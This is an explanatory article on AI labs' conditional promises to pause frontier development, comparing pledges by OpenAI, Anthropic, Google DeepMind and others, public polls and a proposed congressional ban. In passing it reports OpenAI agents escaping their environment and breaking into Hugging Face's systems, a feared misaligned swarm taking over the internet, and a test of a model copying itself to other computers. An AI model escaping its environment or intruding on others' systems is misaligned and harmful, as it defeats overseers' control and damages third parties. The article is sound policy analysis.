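# Conditional pause commitments: should an AI lab stop if humanity judges AGI too dangerous?

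## What is a conditional pause commitment?

A conditional pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop building more capable systems if a stated condition is met. The condition might be a dangerous result in the developer's own tests, a similar pause by its competitors, or a judgement by society that the work has become too risky. Only a few companies, known as labs or frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

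Several labs are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and the differences matter once a lab promises to stop. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes an economic definition to OpenAI, under which AGI is AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. A model that outperformed people at most paid work but failed at ordinary unpaid tasks would meet the economic definition but might not meet the other.

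The 2023 statement also shows why OpenAI would discuss stopping work on AGI, which it exists to build. It wrote that AGI would carry a serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, and that the company would operate as if these risks were existential, meaning that they could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

### "We'd respect that"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly promised to stop building AGI if people wanted him to. Rufo Guerreschi, who heads the Trustless Computing Association and campaigns for global governance of AI, reported the promise in February 2024 in *Can OpenAI's "$7 trillion plan" become the seed of a global, federal...*. He asked whether the company would really stop if the public told it to, and wrote that Altman had settled the question by saying "We'd respect that" in a November 2023 interview with *Time*.

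The reported wording and setting then changed. A month later, in *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium*, Guerreschi described a promise to stop all AGI development if humanity jointly decided it was too dangerous. By June, in *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition of states*, he had linked the promise to Altman's appearance at the World Governments Summit in the United Arab Emirates in February 2024. Altman does not seem to have made it there. A transcript of the session, ET Now's *Societal Misalignments Worse Than Killer Robots?* (2024), contains neither the question nor the answer, and Newman's Bloomberg article, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a 'regulatory sandbox' for AI* (2024), mentions no promise to stop.

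Altman suggested at the summit that world leaders hold a one-day conference about a global system for the most powerful AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When the Emirati minister for AI pressed him on what a worldwide plan of action would require, he answered, "I honestly don't think that is for OpenAI to say."

Guerreschi's account of the *Time* interview is the source for the three words, and the phrase about humanity jointly deciding is his paraphrase. The promise is still worth examining because it is nearly the simplest form a conditional pause commitment can take.

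### The five parts of a complete pledge

As a statement of attitude, "We'd respect that" is clear enough. As a promise that anyone could hold a company to, it lacks nearly everything. A pledge to pause is complete when a stranger could read it and work out, on any given day, whether the lab ought to be training models. That takes five parts:

- a trigger, the event or finding that obliges the lab to pause;
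- a condition on rivals, which settles whether the lab must stop whatever its competitors do or only if they stop too;
- a scope, which separates the work that stops from the work that carries on;
- a release condition, which must hold before the lab may resume;
- a judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, whether rivals and the lab itself have really stopped, and when the pause may end.

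Here is an invented pledge that has all five. A lab promises to halt, within thirty days, every training run larger than its biggest to date if a named panel of scientists finds that such models could escape human control, provided that its three largest competitors halt theirs. It may resume when the panel finds that developers have dealt with the danger. The panel's inspectors decide which labs have stopped. Every term is open to objection, and people would dispute what "could escape human control" means, but an outsider could tell roughly what would count as breaking the pledge.

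Altman's answer does worse, partly because its trigger is unclear. In Guerreschi's February version, the public tells OpenAI to stop, while in his March version, humanity jointly decides that AGI is too dangerous. A national referendum might well meet the February condition, but it would not meet the March one, because no procedure exists for humanity to decide jointly. The February wording would also cover a public that wanted AGI stopped because it feared for its jobs, but the March wording requires a finding of danger. Under either version, it is unclear whether an opinion poll or a United Nations vote would be enough.

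The answer does not mention rivals. If all of humanity had decided against AGI, every lab would presumably face the same demand, and OpenAI would be promising to join a joint pause, which several labs keep at the same time under shared conditions. If only the American public had decided, OpenAI might be promising a unilateral pause, which a lab keeps whatever its rivals do. OpenAI would give up far more under that promise, since its competitors could take its customers.

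Guerreschi paraphrases the commitment as covering all AGI development. That scope is hard to apply to a company whose ordinary products improve by becoming more general. At the summit, according to the ET Now transcript, Altman described GPT-5, then OpenAI's next model, as simply smarter than its predecessor and therefore better "at everything across the board". It is unclear whether that counted as AGI development, so OpenAI could have stopped everything it labelled AGI research and kept training GPT-5.

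Altman also gave no release condition. The closest thing to one is OpenAI's statement about AGI, published nine months before the interview, that it was not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". That is consistent with "We'd respect that" if Altman had a temporary stop in mind, or if OpenAI would obey a permanent ban it thought mistaken. His answer supports either reading.

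Someone must also judge whether humanity considers AGI too dangerous, and OpenAI has repeatedly looked outside the company for that judge. In the 2023 statement, it wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if needed. The same month, Altman urged governments at the G7 summit to set global standards rather than leave this to the labs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (2026). Until somebody appoints an outside judge, OpenAI itself decides whether the condition has been met, and it has a large financial interest in deciding that it hasn't.

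### What counts as a pause

The scope of a pause causes the most confusion in practice, because people use the word for several different things. Here it means a temporary stop to developing more capable models, which is different from delaying a product's release. A lab can keep a finished model from customers for a year and still continue development throughout, using the model in-house to write code and run experiments for the next one.

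Pacing means slowing the rate at which models gain capability without halting training. A lab that had planned to train its next model with ten times the computing power of the last could pace itself by using only twice as much. Under a pause, it would train neither model. Altman was talking about pacing when he told a podcast in July 2026, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, more than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement about pacing, titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause.

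Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input, makes it harder to choose what a pause should cover. In October 2025, OpenAI was aiming for an AI system that could conduct research entirely on its own by March 2028. By June 2026, The Decoder reports, OpenAI had scaled this back and expected that by then AI might do a significant fraction of its research alongside human staff. Even under the reduced forecast, if a pause halted only large training runs, AI systems would still be able to work on better methods, and the lab could end the pause able to build a much stronger model with the same hardware.

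Timing also matters for the trigger. OpenAI warned in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. If such a juncture lasts three months, a public judgment that takes three years to form would come too late to trigger a pause.

### Stopping for danger, for rivals or for the public

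Promises to pause differ most in what triggers them. Some are if-then commitments based on a lab's own tests: if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, the lab takes a specified protective step, which can include a pause. Labs publish these commitments in safety frameworks, which are their policies on dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The trigger can be quite exact. For example, a lab might promise to pause once a model can carry out 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running there, with 80% reliability on each step, and to resume only when it has evidence that the model will not do so. The lab sees the result first, so it can act early. The drawback is that the lab has usually designed, run and graded the test itself.

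A lab can also stop because of an accident in its own work, even if no failed test, rival or public verdict is involved. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios.

A promise to stop if rivals stop depends on different evidence, because the promising lab cannot see what happens inside other companies' data centres. Outsiders or rivals therefore need some way to verify that a lab has stopped. Even with verification, two labs that each promise to stop once the other has stopped can both keep their word forever without stopping, because each is waiting for the other.

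Altman's reported answer belongs with promises to stop if society objects. The trigger for these promises is political, and it may not match the results of danger tests. A model may fail a test that the public never hears about. The public may also object to a model that passes every test, because it does not trust the tests or does not want machines that outperform people, however well they behave. A lab could therefore keep all its if-then commitments and still continue against the wishes of nearly everyone.

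These promises can be combined. A lab might agree to stop if society objects, but only if its rivals stop as well. The trigger is then society's objection, and the rivals' behaviour becomes an extra condition. Much of the argument about particular pledges is over whether they include that condition.

### The open letter of March 2023

Public argument about pausing began in earnest on 22 March 2023, about eight months before Altman spoke to *Time*, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories held that labs were racing to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

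The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, explains that the institute did not want to ban all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement by Mila, the Quebec institute founded by Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also stresses that the signatories did not consider all AI development dangerous.

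More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no lab paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organised the letter, said that technology executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" (The Guardian, 2023). This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Tegmark also said that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which limits how much we can infer from its failure. The letter was a request, and no lab had promised to pause or had any assurance that the others would.

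The pause in the letter was also unconditional. It had a scope and a minimum length, covered every lab, and was to start at once, whatever the tests showed. Making a pause conditional removes some of the resistance to it. Nobody has to give up anything when they make the promise. People who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree not to build one that proves very dangerous. If the pause comes later, safety researchers will have more capable models to study while it lasts.

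However, a conditional pledge is harder to put in a slogan than "stop for six months." Each added term gives a reluctant company something to dispute, and a badly chosen condition may be met too late or never. Conditional promises are easier to obtain because they require nothing today, but this also makes them easy to give for a company that does not expect to have to keep them.

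## What have AI developers promised so far?

Since 2018, AI developers have made conditional offers to stop. Most of these offers are weaker than the headlines about them, and several are not promises. A complete pledge needs a trigger, a condition on rivals, a scope, a release condition and a judge. Only Anthropic, which named itself as the judge, has published promises that address all five.

### OpenAI offers to help a safer rival

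OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit with no products. Its leaders feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety. They promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

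This promise doesn't require anyone to stop working on AGI. OpenAI would stop competing with the leading lab and assign its own staff to help that lab, so AGI might well arrive sooner.

The trigger is more exact than anything Altman said later, since it has a probability and a deadline. If OpenAI gave a careful rival a 45% chance of building AGI within two years, it could keep competing, but at 55% it would have to start helping. However, OpenAI itself would have to forecast the progress of a competitor's secret research and judge the competitor's values. It is also unclear whether "stop competing" means that OpenAI would have to halt its training runs, or only that it would give up trying to reach AGI first while still selling ChatGPT against the rival's products.

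By 2026, Anthropic was a plausible candidate for the safer project. It was founded by former OpenAI employees and presents itself as the careful lab. Karpf (2026), whose article *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* is hostile to Anthropic's chief executive, judged that the company was winning the AI race. OpenAI kept competing. It could argue that Anthropic is not careful enough, or that Anthropic has less than a 50% chance of reaching AGI within two years, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

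The OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival may no longer be in force. In April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles for OpenAI, and it is unclear whether they replace the promise or apply alongside it, so a rival would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

### A hunger strike and an answer to Bloomberg

In November 2023, Altman reportedly said, "We'd respect that." In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi and other protesters went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They wanted Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, to say publicly that it would stop if the other leading developers stopped too. Such a statement would not have required Google to do anything more until its rivals agreed.

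Hassabis came close to making that commitment a few months later. When Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him, he said he would back a pause if every company and country joined. The exchange probably comes from their interview at Davos, which Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. In that interview he called talk of the singularity, the point at which AI progress escapes human control, "very premature", and a hypothetical pause is easier to agree to when the danger seems distant.

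Hassabis's condition on rivals is nearly impossible to meet. If it is taken literally, a single startup that refused to pause could release Google from its commitment. A workable version would name the labs that matter, such as the five with the largest training runs. Hassabis was also speaking only about what he would support himself, so it is unclear whether Google's management would agree. He did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

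### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework. It dropped an earlier promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did and adopted promises that depend on what they do. These are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic uses the term "highly capable" for models that automate AI research. Models reach this threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and will likely accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If more computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81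 times more effective (9 × 9).

Anthropic revised the speed test in July so that steady progress does not count, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be far slower without AI tools. For example, if AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, the two effects would cancel out and Anthropic would not have crossed this threshold. The company reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That may be right, but by then a lab could be relying on AI for a large part of its research and still have no obligation to pause.

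Appendix A contains three promises:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections. It will delay its own work as needed until it does.
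- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promise about being in the lead commits it to using that lead for safety. If it were nine months ahead, it would have at most nine months to make its case, and probably fewer, since the lead would stop being significant before it disappeared. Anthropic does not say how many months ahead counts as significant.

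These promises don't cover the case that probably worries people most, in which several labs automate AI research at about the same time and one of them is careless. Anthropic would not have to delay in that case, because it would have no significant lead and not all of its competitors would be safe. For example, if OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both show that their models were under control but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not, Anthropic would no longer have to match the other two. In April, Anthropic added a provision saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the appendix does not require it, but this does not commit it to pause.

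Anthropic also has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it can carry on when it is uncertain. Such evidence will be rare because labs guard their research closely, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. A promise to pause unless it had clear evidence that a careless rival was close behind would have been a much heavier obligation.

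Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, ultimately decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve it. Outside reviewers must examine the company's risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important material. They can publish their criticism but cannot order a pause.

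### June 2026: two labs ask for a brake

Anthropic's next statement was warmer in tone but weaker in substance. The company's in-house institute published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June (the date given by Scientific American). They reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May. They warned that AI able to build its own successor could come sooner than most institutions were ready for, and wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing.

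Fortune (2026) reported what Favaro and Clark wrote as Anthropic urging an industry-wide pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also took it as a call for the leading labs to slow down or stop. But the closest Favaro and Clark came to a promise was "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", and only on two conditions. Labs must have systems for checking on one another worldwide, and the other developers at or near the frontier must verifiably slow down or pause too.

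"Expect" is a weak verb for a pledge. If Anthropic carried on after everyone else had stopped, its prediction would have been wrong, but it could say that it had broken no promise. Its condition on rivals is better than Hassabis's because it covers only the developers who matter. But the choice between slowing and pausing leaves the scope unclear, since a lab could count as slowing down if it made its next training run a tenth smaller.

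Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those are three of the five parts of a pledge, but they didn't specify any of them for Anthropic.

According to Fudan University, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing days before the offer, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing does not show that the offer was insincere, but investors are unlikely to worry about an offer that takes effect only once a global verification system exists.

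In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki went further in June 2026, calling for an international body that could slow development.

That plan includes a body to judge the danger, which Favaro and Clark left out, but the body does not yet exist and would presumably have to write the rest of the pledge. The plan also commits OpenAI to very little. If governments gave such a body legal authority, OpenAI would have to obey it whether or not the company had asked for one. OpenAI would be committing to more if it promised to slow down before the law required it to.

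### July 2026: a request to the US government

Hassabis made a similar proposal in July. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted an American-led standards body, modelled on the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. It would examine the most capable models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. The body would be the judge that his earlier answer lacked. However, he had wanted every country to join a pause, and an American-led body would have trouble giving orders to labs in China.

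The lab employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out the same month. An earlier copy listed 1,171 signatories, and the number had reached 1,386 by September. The signatories warned that AI capabilities could soon outpace people's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development.

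None of the signatories promised to slow a project, turn down work or resign if the tools never came, and no lab signed as a company. The lack of a promise is more striking because many of them run the research in question, and several could order a slower pace. They include Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI.

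John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, gave the best case for signing. He wrote in a personal comment that the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need ways to coordinate. A lab that assumes its rivals would never slow down has no reason to prepare for a joint pause, and the signatures of those rivals' chief scientists are some evidence against that assumption. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved, a step the statement does not include.

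### 12 September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

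Amodei was asking for pacing, not a pause. Labs would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier lab gives a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination:** labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of agreement are legally difficult.
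- **Global coordination:** the United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. It did so immediately, without waiting for rivals, so this part of the plan is unconditional, but it does not commit Anthropic to slowing down. The evaluators could see how fast Anthropic was moving, but Amodei set no speed for them to hold it to. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, added that the bank supervisors Amodei used as his model have an effect only because government penalties back them.

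The two coordination steps concern speed, but they are proposals for other people to act on. Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He also wrote in the essay that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Unless the American lead is at least a year, labs in democracies cannot gain that time by themselves, and the plan depends on the step that he admits may be much harder to achieve.

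Amodei's description of the summer, with progress speeding up drastically because AI is building AI, also sounds a lot like Anthropic's threshold for a highly capable model in Appendix A, although the threshold requires the rate of progress to have doubled. But he also wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. If so, Anthropic probably could not show that it was alone in the lead. It would then have to delay only if its own protections fell short and it had strong evidence that every rival at that level was safe.

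Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it came out. He had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023 but, as Berkowitz notes, had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work.

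None of these messages contains a number, a date or a condition, so nobody could show that any of the three had broken his word. Moreover, Hassabis was by then Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Altman also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development, and that the company had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen safeguards. Neither amounts to a promise to pause. In an interview released that Saturday, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up a stock market listing for the year is a real sacrifice and better evidence of seriousness than the endorsement.

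David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Neither company has publicly committed to slower progress since. On 29 September, Amodei, Musk and other technology executives signed an accord at the White House. It consists of voluntary steps such as internal controls and outside audits, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

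Amodei seems to have moved the other way. In September he proposed that democracies slow down first, as far as their lead allowed. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026) reported that he wanted the industry, including Anthropic, to slow down only if the slowdown was global, others could verify it, and it covered China. If the report is accurate, he no longer proposes that democracies slow down first, and Anthropic would not have to slow down if China refused.

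### Labs that have promised nothing

Meta has made no promise to stop that depends on rivals or on society, although Zhao signed the July statement. Musk's AI company has offered only his three words. Neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence has made such a promise as a company, although Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, also signed the statement. Google as a company has not adopted what Hassabis said to Chang.

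DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which are among China's leading developers, are not known to have made such a promise. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Fudan University's commentary shows that Chinese academics follow the argument, but it does not represent any lab's position. Meta, xAI and Zhipu signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul not to develop models whose risks they could not keep within set limits. These if-then commitments do not include a promise to match a rival's pause.

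Hassabis wanted every country to join a pause, Favaro and Clark wanted labs in several countries to join, and Amodei now reportedly insists that China join. Their offers cannot take effect without Chinese companies, which have made no similar offer.

| Promise or statement | Trigger | Condition on rivals | Scope | Release condition | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 (standing unclear) | A safer project nears AGI, for example with better-than-even odds within two years | The rival is careful and ahead; it need not stop | "Competing", undefined | None | OpenAI |
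| Altman's "We'd respect that", 2023 | The public, or humanity, objects | None stated | All AGI development, in Guerreschi's paraphrase | None | None |
| Hassabis to Chang, 2026 | None | Every company and country joins | A pause, undefined | None | None |
| Anthropic's Appendix A, when in the lead | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | No competitor is close | Development and deployment | A strong safety case, or loss of the lead | Anthropic |
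| Anthropic's Appendix A, when rivals are careful | Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs | Every competitor at that level can show strong safety | Development and deployment | Anthropic matches their protections | Anthropic |
| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | None | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | Slowing or pausing, amount unstated | None | None |
| OpenAI's plan, June 2026 | "If needed" | None stated | The most advanced development | None | An international body that does not exist |
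| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None; Anthropic committed at once | None | Access for evaluators, with no limit on training | None | Outside evaluators |
| Amodei's coordination steps, September 2026 | None; he wants to start now | Labs in democracies, then authoritarian states | The rate of progress, amount unstated | None | Not settled |
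| Endorsements by Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September 2026 | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise | No promise |

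## Who could judge AGI too dangerous for humanity, and must a lab obey?

"We'd respect that" is a promise to accept someone else's verdict. Humanity as a whole has no way to deliver one, so a smaller group would have to decide on its behalf. That group might be poll respondents, scientists, a national legislature, the states that sign a treaty, the United Nations or a citizens' assembly. Each would leave many people out, and so far only opinion polls have produced anything like a verdict.

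### Opinion polls

For polls to deliver the verdict, they would have to show a large majority for stopping, ideally found by several pollsters asking different questions. Americans have come close to that on the speed of AI. In February, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll published in October had a similar result, with 64% saying too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

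People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily want it to stop. In September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

What people tell pollsters about stopping depends heavily on the question, as three surveys show. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports one of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In September 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on a survey by the polling firm Data for Progress, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders.

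| Survey | Proposal | Alternative on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause on advanced AI until there is proof that it is safe | None | 64% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | None | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| AI Policy Institute | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
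| AI Policy Institute | The same ban | Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Common Dreams | A pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | None | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred the ban to no regulation by 46 points, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 45 points. Many who chose the ban over no regulation seem to have been rejecting an unregulated industry, and the institute interprets the result the same way. The 82% figure probably overstates support too, because respondents had nothing to weigh the statement against and few people would defend building something that nobody can control.

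The Future of Life Institute's survey has a similar problem. Besides the 64% who supported an immediate pause, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both, although a lab can't do both at once. Some of them may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. Others may have meant only that they favor caution.

A lab that had promised to respect public opinion could find a poll to justify either stopping or continuing. A serious pledge would specify the poll question and the answer options in advance. For example, a lab might promise to stop if at least 60% of adults, in two surveys by firms it does not pay, chose a pause over mandatory safety standards. Based on the June 2026 result, that lab would probably continue.

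Everyone in these surveys lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, as saying, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that his institute had asked, though its survey covered only 2,000 Americans.

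### Scientific consensus

Aguirre was promoting the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute launched on 22 October 2025 (covered the same day in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

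More than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

The prohibition would not cover AGI. A lab would not violate the ban by building an AI that matched people at most intellectual work, at least until that AI began to design something better.

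The consensus test is very hard to pass while experts disagree. Suppose 70% of AI researchers thought labs could build superintelligence safely and 30% feared it would kill everyone. Few people would call that a broad consensus on safety, so the prohibition would stay. But a lab that had promised to stop once there was a scientific consensus that its work was too dangerous could keep going under the same split.

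It is also unclear who counts as a scientist for this purpose. Many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the labs. Giving them a vote would let people with large financial stakes help decide, but much of the expertise would be missing without them.

No scientific body is responsible for judging whether AGI is too dangerous for humanity. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, but its reports are not supposed to prescribe policy. Consensus can also take a long time. Governments set up the equivalent panel on climate change in 1988, and it first called human influence on warming unequivocal in 2021.

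Superintelligence would fail a test of public opinion today on almost any reading of that test. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full account of the Future of Life Institute's survey, reports that about 64% of respondents thought either that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI" or that developers should first confirm they could control it and make it safe. Only 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

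Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed more than this when he said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone as opposed except the 5% who had chosen "as quickly as possible", so his figure included the undecided and people who were happy to leave the matter to business.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the scientific test but not the public one. The prohibition would remain if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe but most people still did not want it.

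Despite these gaps, the statement's two tests improve on the labs' own release conditions in one respect, since people outside the labs would have to be convinced. Anthropic's policy lets Anthropic decide whether its own safety case is good enough to end a delay.

### A vote in Congress

A legislature's verdict would be a law, which is much easier to recognise than a consensus. Sanders proposed one on 3 September 2026, when he said that the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September.

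Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity;
- a pause in developing the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules;
- federal approval, after the pause, before a company deploys an advanced system;
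- penalties that in some cases reach 20 years in prison.

The pause would end when the rules existed, even if no one had shown that advanced AI was safe. A department whose leaders disliked the pause could end it by writing weak rules quickly. The approval requirement, as Fortune describes it, applies to deployment, so unless the department's rules also covered training, a lab could resume building stronger models for its own use.

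The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. But 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the proposal in the Data for Progress survey, according to Common Dreams. Data for Progress published that result before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, so respondents were judging an outline.

Congress represents only Americans, but it has unusual power over AI because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's AI company are all American. No other legislature could stop so many of the leading labs with one law. Congress could not stop DeepSeek or Alibaba, though, and nobody in Nigeria or Brazil would have a say.

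### Treaties and the Team Human campaign

No treaty to stop or slow AI exists. One would carry more weight than a single country's law, because it would represent several countries whose governments had agreed to implement it. But it wouldn't represent states that refused to sign, or many people in states that did sign, if their governments don't answer to them.

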